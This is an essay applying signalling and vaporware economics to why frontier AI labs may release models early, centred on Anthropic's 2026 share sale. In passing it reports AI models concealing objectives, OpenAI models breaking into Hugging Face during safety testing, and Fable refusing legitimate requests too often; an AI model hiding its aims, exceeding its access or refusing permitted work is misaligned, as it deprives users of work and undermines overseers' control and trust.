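# Early AI releases as signals of technical leadership, and what they cost in safety

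## What an AI release tells outsiders, and when it comes too early

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was considering releasing a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, which its rival OpenAI had launched two weeks before. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and some investors had begun to doubt its lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the whole industry to slow down. Three unnamed people described the deliberations in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026); Anthropic declined to comment.

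Frontier developers, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They know much more about those models than investors, job candidates and competitors do. A general release, which opens a model to any customer or member of the public, lets outsiders check the model for themselves, so a lab that wants a reputation for technical leadership has a reason to release. Sometimes it has a reason to release before the model is ready, and then people who had no say in the timing may bear part of the harm. Economists have long studied the same incentive in other industries, in work on signalling, product preannouncement and preemption (acting early to win a reward that goes to whoever is first).

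### What outsiders cannot see

Most obviously, outsiders cannot see the models a lab has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they sell, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The public has seen only samples of these models' work, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of Claude.

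Deployment lag is the time between a developer having a capability internally and outsiders being able to observe it. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, give two examples of long lags at OpenAI. The company finished pretraining GPT-4 (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) about seven months before releasing it, and it kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Writing while Anthropic was still withholding its Mythos model from the public, they guessed that a lab employee's private information was worth about as much to a safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They thought competition was shortening the lag, and that it might lengthen again if one company got far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals. The accounts Mills gathered in November suggest that the lag has begun to lengthen, although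 they come from employees alarmed about a model, who are not a neutral sample.

Research speed is harder still to observe. Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before first selling stock, that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, anyone who buys the shares is betting on a rate of progress that outsiders can't measure. The company also has little reason to help them measure it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a lab with exclusive use of a system that speeds up research has every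 reason to guard that advantage.

Outsiders would also like to know how often a model fails, ignores a restriction or conceals what it is doing. The developer does not fully know this either, so it could not share all of it even if it chose to. Anthropic warned in the same filing that it may become less able to measure how well its models' behaviour matches the company's intentions as the models get better at hiding their objectives.

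Investors care about this because they are pricing the lab's future position. Some told Reuters in September that they were re-evaluating Anthropic's lead in tools for businesses. Others did not see Astra as a great threat, since large companies are slow to change suppliers. Investors generally expected the lead to keep changing hands with each generation of models. If they are right, a release is evidence of leadership only for a short time.

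A job candidate faces a similar problem, with more at stake personally. Buck and Anders count access to the newest models among the advantages of working at a lab, but an applicant cannot try those models before accepting a job. Lab employees also watch their rivals' progress. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) described OpenAI employees demoralised by Anthropic's growth, and executives at both companies pressing their bankers for the rival's share-sale plans until some banks put up internal barriers. Rivals want this information to help them decide where to put people and computing power. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

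Outsiders can answer only some of these questions from a release. It shows the minimum the lab could do at some earlier date, but not how much more capability the lab is holding back. It can also be a misleading measure of research speed. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, but the company said it had been building the model for many months, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the information that outsiders need about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Outsiders can learn a lot about capabilities by trying out a released model, but much less about the other three.

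### Signals, cheap talk and vaporware

A signal is an action from which others can infer something they cannot see. For example, a used-car seller who includes a two-year warranty signals that the car is reliable, because the warranty would be expensive to honour if the car kept breaking down. This is a costly signal, meaning one that costs more for those who lack the hidden quality than for those who have it. If the seller only says that the car has never given any trouble, that is cheap talk, a claim that costs nothing to make and that the buyer cannot check at the time.

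A preannouncement is a public statement about a product before anyone can buy or use it, such as a sign in an empty shop window promising a bakery by spring. Vaporware is a preannounced product that arrives much later than promised or not at all. If the bakery still hasn't opened three years later, it is vaporware, and if the owner knew from the start that the promise was false, it is intentional vaporware.

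Any lab can claim that its model is too powerful to release, and outsiders initially have no way to check. *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that some of the public hear this claim as a familiar form of boasting by AI companies. A mathematical proof is better evidence, since others can check it line by line without access to the model. A general release allows much wider checking, because thousands of people will try the model on their own problems, and a weak model will disappoint them publicly. Formal signalling models address whether the risk of public failure is large enough to keep weaker labs from imitating stronger ones.

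### From a finished training run to general release

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which the company's staff could use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Buck and Anders put the interval at one month, which suggests that outsiders can date internal use only roughly. Employees also do real work with the models during this period. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits the new model with helping its engineers, before release, to finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A lab can choose to shorten this stage, but its engineers then have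 less chance to find the model's faults before release.

The developer's own safety tests overlap with internal use. It reports them in a system card, which sets out a model's measured capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking, alignment and the strength of the safeguards. Many labs also commit in advance to procedures set out in safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists features these policies share: thresholds of dangerous capability, security for the model's files, limits on misuse, and conditions for halting a deployment.

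A lab can easily cut back on safety tests without anyone noticing. If it runs fewer tests, or tries less hard to draw out the worst the model can do, the results will look better. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the greatest danger that tests detect as a lower bound on the danger a model can pose, so inadequate testing biases the estimate downwards. They name competition between labs as one cause of poor testing.

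Developers can also speed up work on safeguards, and this does not necessarily make a release less safe. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set Fable 5's misuse filters strictly so that it could put the model on general release "both safely and quickly" in June 2026. The filters sometimes caught harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic saved time on fine-tuning the filters, but this made the model less convenient to use. If the strict filters did block the dangerous requests, the faster release did not make anyone less safe.

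Outside testers are in a weaker position. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that cuts them off at a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to the arrangement being voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side." Outside testing is probably the easiest stage to shorten, since a tester who complains risks losing access to the next model.

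Many models then go to selected partners. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 to a group of "Alpha customers" for several weeks, Kahn reported. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, two months before it offered any model of that class to everyone, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). A developer can skip partner access unless a government intervenes. For example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed its capabilities, and the public got access on July 9, 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

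Even a general release may leave out some of a model's abilities. When OpenAI announced that Astra would soon be broadly available, it initially reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones.

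A lab in a hurry to impress has little reason to shorten training, because a shorter run tends to produce a weaker model. It has more reason to cut time from the stages between training and release, where cuts are hard for outsiders to see. An extra two weeks of testing, for example, wouldn't raise the model's scores.

### Two meanings of "premature"

A release is premature when it comes earlier than the developer would choose if it had to bear all the harm the release may cause. The safety cost is the extra expected harm from releasing early, or the tests and safeguards the lab gave up to do so. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the lab bears whatever a court or its customers later make it pay. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single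 insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. A company cannot fully bear a loss that large, so it will leave some of it out when deciding when to release.

This standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe the date a lab would have chosen under full responsibility. It also counts only harms. Early access may benefit others without profiting the developer, for instance when defenders find security holes before attackers do, so a release could be premature by this definition and still do more good than harm.

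In the procedural sense, a release is premature if it comes before the developer has finished the tests it planned. This sense is easier to check, because an outsider needs only the plan and the record of what the developer did.

A release can follow the lab's testing procedure and still be premature in the economic sense. Suppose a lab plans four weeks of tests for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, completes them all, and releases on schedule. It knows that criminals will probably use the model against small businesses, and that better filters would take two more months. It would wait for the filters if it had to pay for the break-ins, but it does not have to. A release can also be premature only in the procedural sense, as when a lab skips the last planned tests of a small model that can do nothing new. Compressed testing, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, is hard to judge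 in the procedural sense, because a lab can complete every planned test but do each one badly.

Both senses concern the release, but delaying a release does not prevent harm that starts inside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators want outside testing during training. That is a good argument for testing earlier, but the release date still matters because the public can misuse a model only once they have it.

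### Three motives for releasing early

A lab may release early to show what it can do, to win customers before a rival does, or to learn from real use. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what else would serve the same purpose. A verified proof or a credible outside test might show capability nearly as well as a general release. To win customers, the lab has to sell a product at a price they will pay before they sign with someone else. Learning from real use requires people to use the model in their ordinary work, though a few hundred partners may teach the lab much of what it needs to know.

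If the model under discussion in September was Claude Opus 5.5, the race for customers explains the timing better than a wish to prove technical leadership to investors. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days after the report, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described the models as cheaper versions for everyday business use, with no major step up in capability, and as part of a price war. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date and that outside groups had evaluated it. Winning customers and impressing investors are overlapping motives, because investors treat customers' choices as evidence of quality. Investors were worried partly because Astra had about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, against about 8% for Claude Fable.

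ChatGPT's launch in 2022 mixed motives in another way. Altman told staff to fast-track a chatbot after OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on one, four people told Reuters, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. By that account, OpenAI was racing to be first. But Buck and Anders recall that the public's reaction seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built ChatGPT, so the release also taught OpenAI something its internal use had not.

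Companies seldom admit to rushing a release. OpenAI's Fidji Simo denied that the code red was the reason GPT-5.2 came out when it did. Outside customers had already spent several weeks with the model, which is evidence that OpenAI had not thrown it together in response to Gemini 3, but does not establish why the company released it that particular week.

Unlike the other motives, learning from use can make up for some of the lost safety, because the developer can fix the faults that users find. But users mostly complain about what gets in their way. After customers objected to how often Fable refused legitimate requests, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. People harmed by the misuse of a model may never have been its customers, and their complaints take longer to reach the lab.

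## When an early release can prove technical leadership

Economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why employers might pay more for workers with a degree even if the degree taught them nothing they use at work. Studying takes less effort for able people than for others. Employers can't see ability, but they can see the degree, and if only able people find it worth the effort, the degree identifies them. An early AI release can identify a capable lab to investors, job candidates and rivals in the same way.

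### Spence's model with a strong and a weak lab

In this version, a lab is either strong or weak, and only the lab knows which. It chooses whether to release early or wait. Outsiders judge its strength from this choice, and a lab they think is strong can raise money more cheaply and hire better people. The result is an equilibrium if neither kind of lab would gain by acting differently and the outsiders' beliefs match what strong and weak labs actually do.

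In an invented example, being thought strong is worth 10 to a lab and being thought weak is worth 0. Half of all labs are strong, so a lab that outsiders know nothing about gets 5. Releasing early costs a strong lab 2, because its model is nearly ready. It costs a weak lab 12, because its model fails in public and the lab must pay for repairs, refunds and damages.

Suppose outsiders take an early release as proof of strength. A strong lab then nets 8 by releasing early, while a weak lab would net −2. Either lab gets 0 by waiting, so only strong labs release early, and outsiders are right to treat an early release as proof of strength.

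If outsiders bear 8 of the weak lab's 12, the weak lab bears only 4. Copying the strong lab would then bring it 10 − 4 = 6, so it copies. Once both kinds of lab release early, outsiders learn nothing from a release, so they value every lab that releases at the average of 5. The strong lab then nets 3 and the weak lab nets 1, whereas each would get 5 if neither could release early.

| | Strong lab nets | Weak lab nets | Harm to outsiders from each weak lab |
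|---|---|---|---|
| Weak lab pays its full cost | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders bear 8 of the 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Neither can release early | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both labs would prefer to wait together, but outsiders' opinion of labs that wait stops them. If outsiders assume that any such lab is weak, waiting brings 0, so releasing early is better even for a net gain of 1. The weak lab would stop releasing early if outsiders gave a waiting lab more than a 10% chance of being strong, because it would then get more than 1 by waiting. If outsiders thought no worse of labs that wait than of labs that release, both would wait and get 5 each.

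Outsiders have some reason to suspect that a lab that waits is weak, because waiting saves the weak lab 4 and the strong lab only 2. But a lab may also wait because it takes safety seriously or wants to keep the model for its own research. The more common outsiders believe those reasons are, the less they can infer from a delay. The rush to release could therefore end if outsiders came to think those reasons were more common, even if every cost in the example stayed the same.

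The signal weakens gradually as outsiders bear more of the harm from a weak lab's early release. In this example, the weak lab begins to gain from copying when outsiders bear more than 2 of its 12. If they bear 4, a quarter of weak labs release early, a lab that releases has an 80% chance of being strong, and the strong lab nets 6 instead of 8. Once outsiders bear more than 7, all the weak labs copy. Weak labs have less to lose from releasing early when outsiders bear the harm, so an early release is weaker evidence of strength. Strong labs lose from this too, so they have a selfish reason to want weaker rivals to pay for the harm they cause.

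Spence's argument requires an early release to hurt a weak lab more than a strong one, which is only partly true for AI. A weak lab risks more embarrassment, because a poor model disappoints its users in public. But misuse is a greater risk with a strong lab's model, because a more capable model is more useful to criminals. If labs had to pay for all the harm from misuse, an early release might hurt a strong lab more than a weak one, and holding a model back would become the better sign of strength. Labs pay for only part of that harm, so an early release can still identify a strong lab while doing far more harm than the 2 in the example.

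### Hurrying when nobody is fooled

A lab may also have reason to hurry when it knows no more about its own strength than investors do. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows how. The managers in his model care about both today's share price and the firm's long-run value. They can raise this year's earnings at the expense of later years without investors seeing, for instance by cutting useful spending. But investors know managers are tempted to do this, so they estimate how much earnings are inflated and subtract that amount. On average, they price the firm correctly.

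The managers inflate the results anyway. If one manager stopped, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and the share price would be too low. Economists call this signal jamming, because the manager interferes with the figure investors use to judge the firm's quality.

The same argument might apply to an AI lab that is about to sell shares. Suppose each month of apparent lead adds 6 to the proceeds, and the lab can gain a month by cutting a month of testing. The first month cut costs it 2 in later repairs and lost customers, the second 5 and the third 9, so it cuts two months, gaining 12 at a cost of 7. Investors expect every lab to do this and take 12 off the price, which leaves the lab 7 worse off than if no lab had cut its testing. Yet if it alone finished its tests, it would lose the 12 and save only the 7. If outsiders bore half the cost of each month cut, the third month would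 cost the lab 4.5 and bring in 6, so the lab would cut that one too.

Spence's model predicts waste where weak labs can imitate strong ones. Stein's model predicts waste even when nobody seriously doubts a lab's quality, and more waste the more the lab cares about its current share price. A company cares most about that price when it is about to sell shares.

### Investors and the 2026 listings

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic confidentially sent US regulators a draft of its S-1. Fortune (2026) took the filing, and the company's decision to publicise it, as a signal that Anthropic intended to reach the public markets before OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026), listing first would bring an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cites analysts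 who thought that being first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once. This was a race to sell shares rather than to release a model, but a company about to sell shares wants investors to think well of its technology at the time of the sale.

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and that OpenAI does not plan to list until next year. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19.

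Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. Ortutay expected it to run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more. Mowshowitz read the accounts more favourably, calculating that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Both can be right, because the company could pay its bills for the coming year without the offering but has commitments several times larger than its cash. It will therefore depend on investors' good opinion for years.

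The offering also allows a rough estimate of what that opinion was worth. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares, so a 1% higher price would have brought it about $800 million more. If a release in the weeks before the sale could have raised the price even that much, the reward would have been large for almost any company.

Anthropic says on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

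In Stein's model, managers focus on the short term partly because they fear a takeover, which Anthropic's founders have little reason to fear. But they still have to sell more shares or borrow to meet the company's commitments, and they compete for staff who receive part of their pay in shares, so the arrangement removes only some of the pressure. Some investors might also discount the stock because of the company's public-benefit duties, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June. PitchBook (2026), which supplies data to investors, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and thought the details could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

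Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) adds that the company did not identify the model, say when the delay happened or explain whether the delay changed the launch schedule.

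Warnings of this kind are weak evidence of what a company will do. Risks take up nearly a third of the 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), but Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in the same article that companies going public commonly list many risks. Listing a risk helps protect a company if investors later sue, so a company will mention a possible slowdown whether or not it expects one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. That omission matters because a company doesn't bear the harm its early release does to everyone else, and so has too little reason to delay.

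The disclosure of the delay is better evidence than the warnings, because it describes something Anthropic did, and US law makes a company liable to buyers of its shares for false statements about important facts. Investors could read about the delay and still paid more than the company had first asked, so they did not assume that every lab which waits is weak. But they may have approved of this delay because it protected the company's most valuable property from theft, and they might react differently to one that protected strangers from misuse.

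Mowshowitz thought the filing understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded from it that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A lab in the worked example would take the same position, because it gets 5 if all labs wait but risks getting 0 if it waits alone.

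Regulators, as well as investors, pay attention to an AI company in the months before it goes public. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced new models in September 2026, Axios described OpenAI as the more sober of the two about safety and Anthropic as the more commercially friendly. Both companies were trying to justify enormous spending to Wall Street while assuring regulators that they were being prudent. A release that looks rushed can reassure investors but alarm regulators, and a company that needs official permission to sell a model has to count that alarm as a drawback of hurrying.

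Investors have also punished a lab for showing a product too early. In February 2023 Google published a demonstration of Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After Reuters pointed out the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 8% in a day, wiping out roughly $100 billion of market value. The day before, Microsoft had demonstrated a new version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, so some of the fall may have reflected fear of competition from Microsoft rather than disappointment with Bard.

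Still, the mistake about the telescope was very expensive for Alphabet's shareholders, though it hurt nobody outside the company. If a model helps a thief empty a stranger's bank account, its developer may never learn of it, and the developer's share price may not fall. A lab that responds to this incentive will take more care to avoid mistakes that journalists can spot than to prevent less visible harm.

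### Job candidates

A reputation for leadership helps a lab hire, but little evidence connects hiring with release dates. The closest research is about the freedom to publish scientific papers. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed young biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each had received. Employers that let their scientists publish offered wages about a quarter lower, which suggests that the people they hired valued the freedom to publish that much. Comparing offers to the same person matters because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would otherwise hide the effect. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that young researchers varied widely in how much they valued publishing.

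A paper carries its authors' names, so they can take the credit to their next job, while a model release mostly adds to the company's reputation. Job candidates can see from a release that the people there are good and that the work reaches the public. Both may matter to them, but the studies of publishing don't measure either. A lab could also impress researchers with a paper or a proof, without releasing the model.

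Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities, other companies and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One question was whether labs would release models capable of speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on the government.

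Financial pressure was the most common reason for expecting a release, coming up in 10 of the 25 interviews. One startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. Others mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. Field and colleagues do not list recruitment among the main reasons for releasing a model.

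These are predictions about models that did not yet exist, so they can't establish why a lab released any particular model. The sample is also small and self-selected (25 of the 182 people invited accepted), and only one of the three researchers sorted the answers into themes. Recruitment might have come up more often if the interviewers had asked about it. Even so, people in the industry readily named money when they explained releases, and more of them would probably have mentioned hiring if it were a strong motive.

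### Rivals

A release could discourage a rival by convincing it that it is too far behind to catch up, or it could show the rival what is possible and frighten it into working faster. Which happens depends largely on how far behind the rival believes it is. If the lead passes to a different lab with each generation of models, as most investors seemed to expect in September 2026, a lab that has just lost the lead has good reason to think it can win it back.

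The known cases are mostly of rivals speeding up, as OpenAI did after Gemini 3 and Anthropic considered doing after Astra. They overrepresent this response because a hurried launch is public and often comes with a leaked memo, while reporters have nothing to find when a lab quietly gives up on a line of research.

Researchers seem to expect a release to help rivals too. In 12 of the 25 interviews, Field and colleagues heard that labs would keep models internal to preserve a competitive advantage, because a model that speeds up research would also speed up competitors' research. One doctoral student also mentioned distillation, in which a competitor uses the answers it gets from a better model, once that model is released, to train its own.

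In the worked example, being thought strong was worth 10. That figure combines the value from all audiences, and the part from rivals may well be negative. A lab with plenty of money and no trouble hiring might therefore prefer to be underestimated. The signalling motive should be strongest in labs that need capital soon and weakest in a lab funded by a profitable parent company, although Alphabet's experience with Bard suggests that a parent's shareholders also judge its AI work.

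### What market reactions to releases can show

An event study compares how prices move around the date of a news event with how they would normally have moved. If investors learned nothing new from releases, prices should not react to them in any regular way.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Because many things move bond markets, Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with yield changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years, and concluded that chance was an unlikely explanation.

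They then sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. If the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around a release, they counted the release as good news about progress. Yields fell mainly around those releases. Around the others, the changes were smaller and statistically insignificant. So investors seem to respond to what a release reveals about the speed of AI progress.

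The study can't show that a release raised the standing of the lab behind it, because a government bond pays the same whichever lab is ahead. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because a company's share price mixes expectations about its own profits with beliefs about the whole economy, and they wanted only the beliefs about the economy. A test for signalling would need those profit expectations. They also can't determine why yields fell. Investors might expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. Or AI might be enriching people who save a lot and so want to hold more bonds.

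They also found that yields began to move before the release dates, and noted that outside experts had early access to some of the models. Some of the news may therefore have reached investors before the public could try the models. If it did, a lab that wants to impress the market may gain less from the launch itself than the total movement in yields suggests.

*OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He, 2026) compared the share performance of Taiwanese companies that investors regard as AI stocks with that of similar companies outside AI, around dates when OpenAI announced new technology. The AI stocks did better, and the gap was wider over a longer period. The reaction also depended on how original the product was. This is evidence that investors pay attention to what is new in an announcement, and that one lab's news affects companies abroad. The study has the same limitation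 here, because it measured the effect on other companies rather than on OpenAI. The widening gap is also harder to attribute to one announcement, because AI shares may have been rising faster than others for other reasons.

No study could measure the effect on OpenAI's or Anthropic's share price in those years, because neither company was publicly traded. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, 2026, so their price can now move within minutes of a release by Anthropic or a competitor. If they fall more than AI shares in general when OpenAI releases a strong model, that would be direct evidence that investors use releases to judge who is ahead.

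The best evidence from before the listing comes from prediction markets. Mowshowitz estimated that they implied a fall of only about 4% in Anthropic's value when its third-quarter revenue disappointed. He thought the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had lagged behind competitors' for a while. If he is right, investors had learned this by using the models, or from people who did, well before the sales figures came out.

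### Could revenue explain the dates?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that signalling affects when labs release models, because the revenue lost by waiting is enough to explain why a lab would hurry. A model earns nothing until customers can use it. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, each month of delay would cost the company $560 million.

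This is a strong objection, and for most known releases, including Opus 5.5 in September, revenue is the simpler explanation. The interviews do not help answer the objection, because Field and colleagues counted investor funding and revenue as one kind of financial pressure.

But around a share sale, the gain from impressing investors is similar in size to the gain from extra sales. A 1% higher price in the November offering was worth about $800 million to Anthropic, against $560 million for the month of extra sales in the sceptic's example. The two motives are also hard to separate in principle, since investors judge a lab partly by its revenue. In Stein's model, managers inflate current earnings, which are themselves the signal to investors. Similarly, a lab that cuts its testing short to report higher sales before a listing is seeking revenue in order to impress investors.

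Timing is the most promising way to tell whether a lab releases a model early to earn revenue or to impress investors. A lab has reason to hurry for revenue all year, but its wish to impress investors should be strongest in the months before it raises money. A researcher would need the training completion and release dates of many models from several labs. If the gap between those dates shrinks before share sales and lengthens afterwards, with no matching change in customer demand, signalling to investors is the likelier cause. OpenAI plans to go public next year, which will provide another case.

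Shortages of computing power offer a second test. A lab with no spare chips can't serve many new customers, so a release earns it little. Limited computing power came up in 10 of the 25 interviews as a reason to keep models internal. If a lab short of chips still opens a model to the public, with usage limits so tight that few people can do much with it, the lab probably has a motive other than sales.

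One could also check whether a lab still releases early once it can prove its ability another way, such as with a result that outsiders can check without the model. A lab that was releasing to show its ability could then wait, whereas a lab that wanted revenue would keep to its date. Share prices would be less helpful. A rise after a launch may reflect both the sales investors expect and what they infer about the lab's hidden strength, and even a rise too large for expected sales to justify would only show that investors took the launch as a sign of strength. To learn whether the lab chose the date to send that signal, someone would have to see what its managers wrote to each other at the time.

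## Announcing a product before it exists: preannouncement and vaporware in theory

A lab that wants investors to know how good its unreleased model is could tell them. Talking about a model costs far less than releasing it, and criminals can't misuse a model they have only heard about. If outsiders believed what labs told them, no lab would need to release early to prove its strength. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why firms announce products that nobody can buy yet and when people should believe those announcements, mostly with the computer industry in mind.

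A firm with a product in development can announce it now or wait until it is on sale. An early announcement may persuade customers to wait for the product instead of buying from a competitor, or persuade a competitor to stay out of the market. It may also alert competitors to an opportunity, and it gives the firm's own customers a reason to stop buying the current version. A firm with nothing in development might announce a product to get the same benefits, so customers and competitors have to decide how much to trust an announcement.

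### True announcements that change the winner

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied markets with network effects, in which a product is worth more to each user the more people use compatible products. A new, incompatible technology in such a market has to compete against the old one's installed base, the people who already use it. Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, explains that everyone in Farrell and Saloner's model has the same information and consumers rightly believe every announcement. An announcement matters because it reaches customers before they have committed to the old technology.

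Suppose 100 people own an old word processor and 100 more are about to buy one. A program is worth its quality plus 1 for every 10 people who use it, and nobody buys twice. The old program has a quality of 10, and a better one, with a quality of 25, comes out in two months. If the new program's maker says nothing, the 100 newcomers buy the old program, which is then worth 30 to each user. When the new program comes out, it is worth only 25 to the first person who buys it, so the next buyer also chooses the old one. If the maker announces the new program in advance and the newcomers wait, they all buy it and it is worth 35 to each of them.

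But the 100 original owners never get the extra users, so their program is worth 20 to each of them instead of 30. They lose 1,000 between them, while the newcomers gain 500 at most, because waiting two months reduces their benefit. So a true announcement left the 200 people worse off as a group. With 50 original owners and 150 newcomers, the newcomers would gain twice what the owners lost, so Farrell and Saloner call the effect on welfare ambiguous. They were answering economists who had argued, in defence of IBM, that true information about future products can only help competition.

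In Levy's own model, customers flock to a firm's current product just before an upgrade is due, and pay more for it than it costs to make. A firm whose upgrade will be late therefore gains by announcing an early date, if customers believe it.

### False dates and empty claims

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied firms that announce false release dates to deter rivals. In their model, a firm knows its own cost of developing a product, but a potential rival does not. A low-cost firm can finish early, and the rival would rather not compete with it. An early date therefore signals low costs, and can deter entry even when it is false. A firm that misses its date incurs a penalty, and only firms with intermediate costs announce false dates.

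The pattern is easiest to see if the penalty grows with the delay. Suppose keeping the rival out is worth 10 and each month of delay costs 2. A low-cost firm needs six months and truthfully announces that. A firm that needs nine months can announce the same date, pay 6 for being three months late and still gain 4. A firm that needs twelve months would pay 12 to gain 10, so it admits that it is slow. The rival knows that some of the six-month dates are false but stays out as long as enough of them are true.

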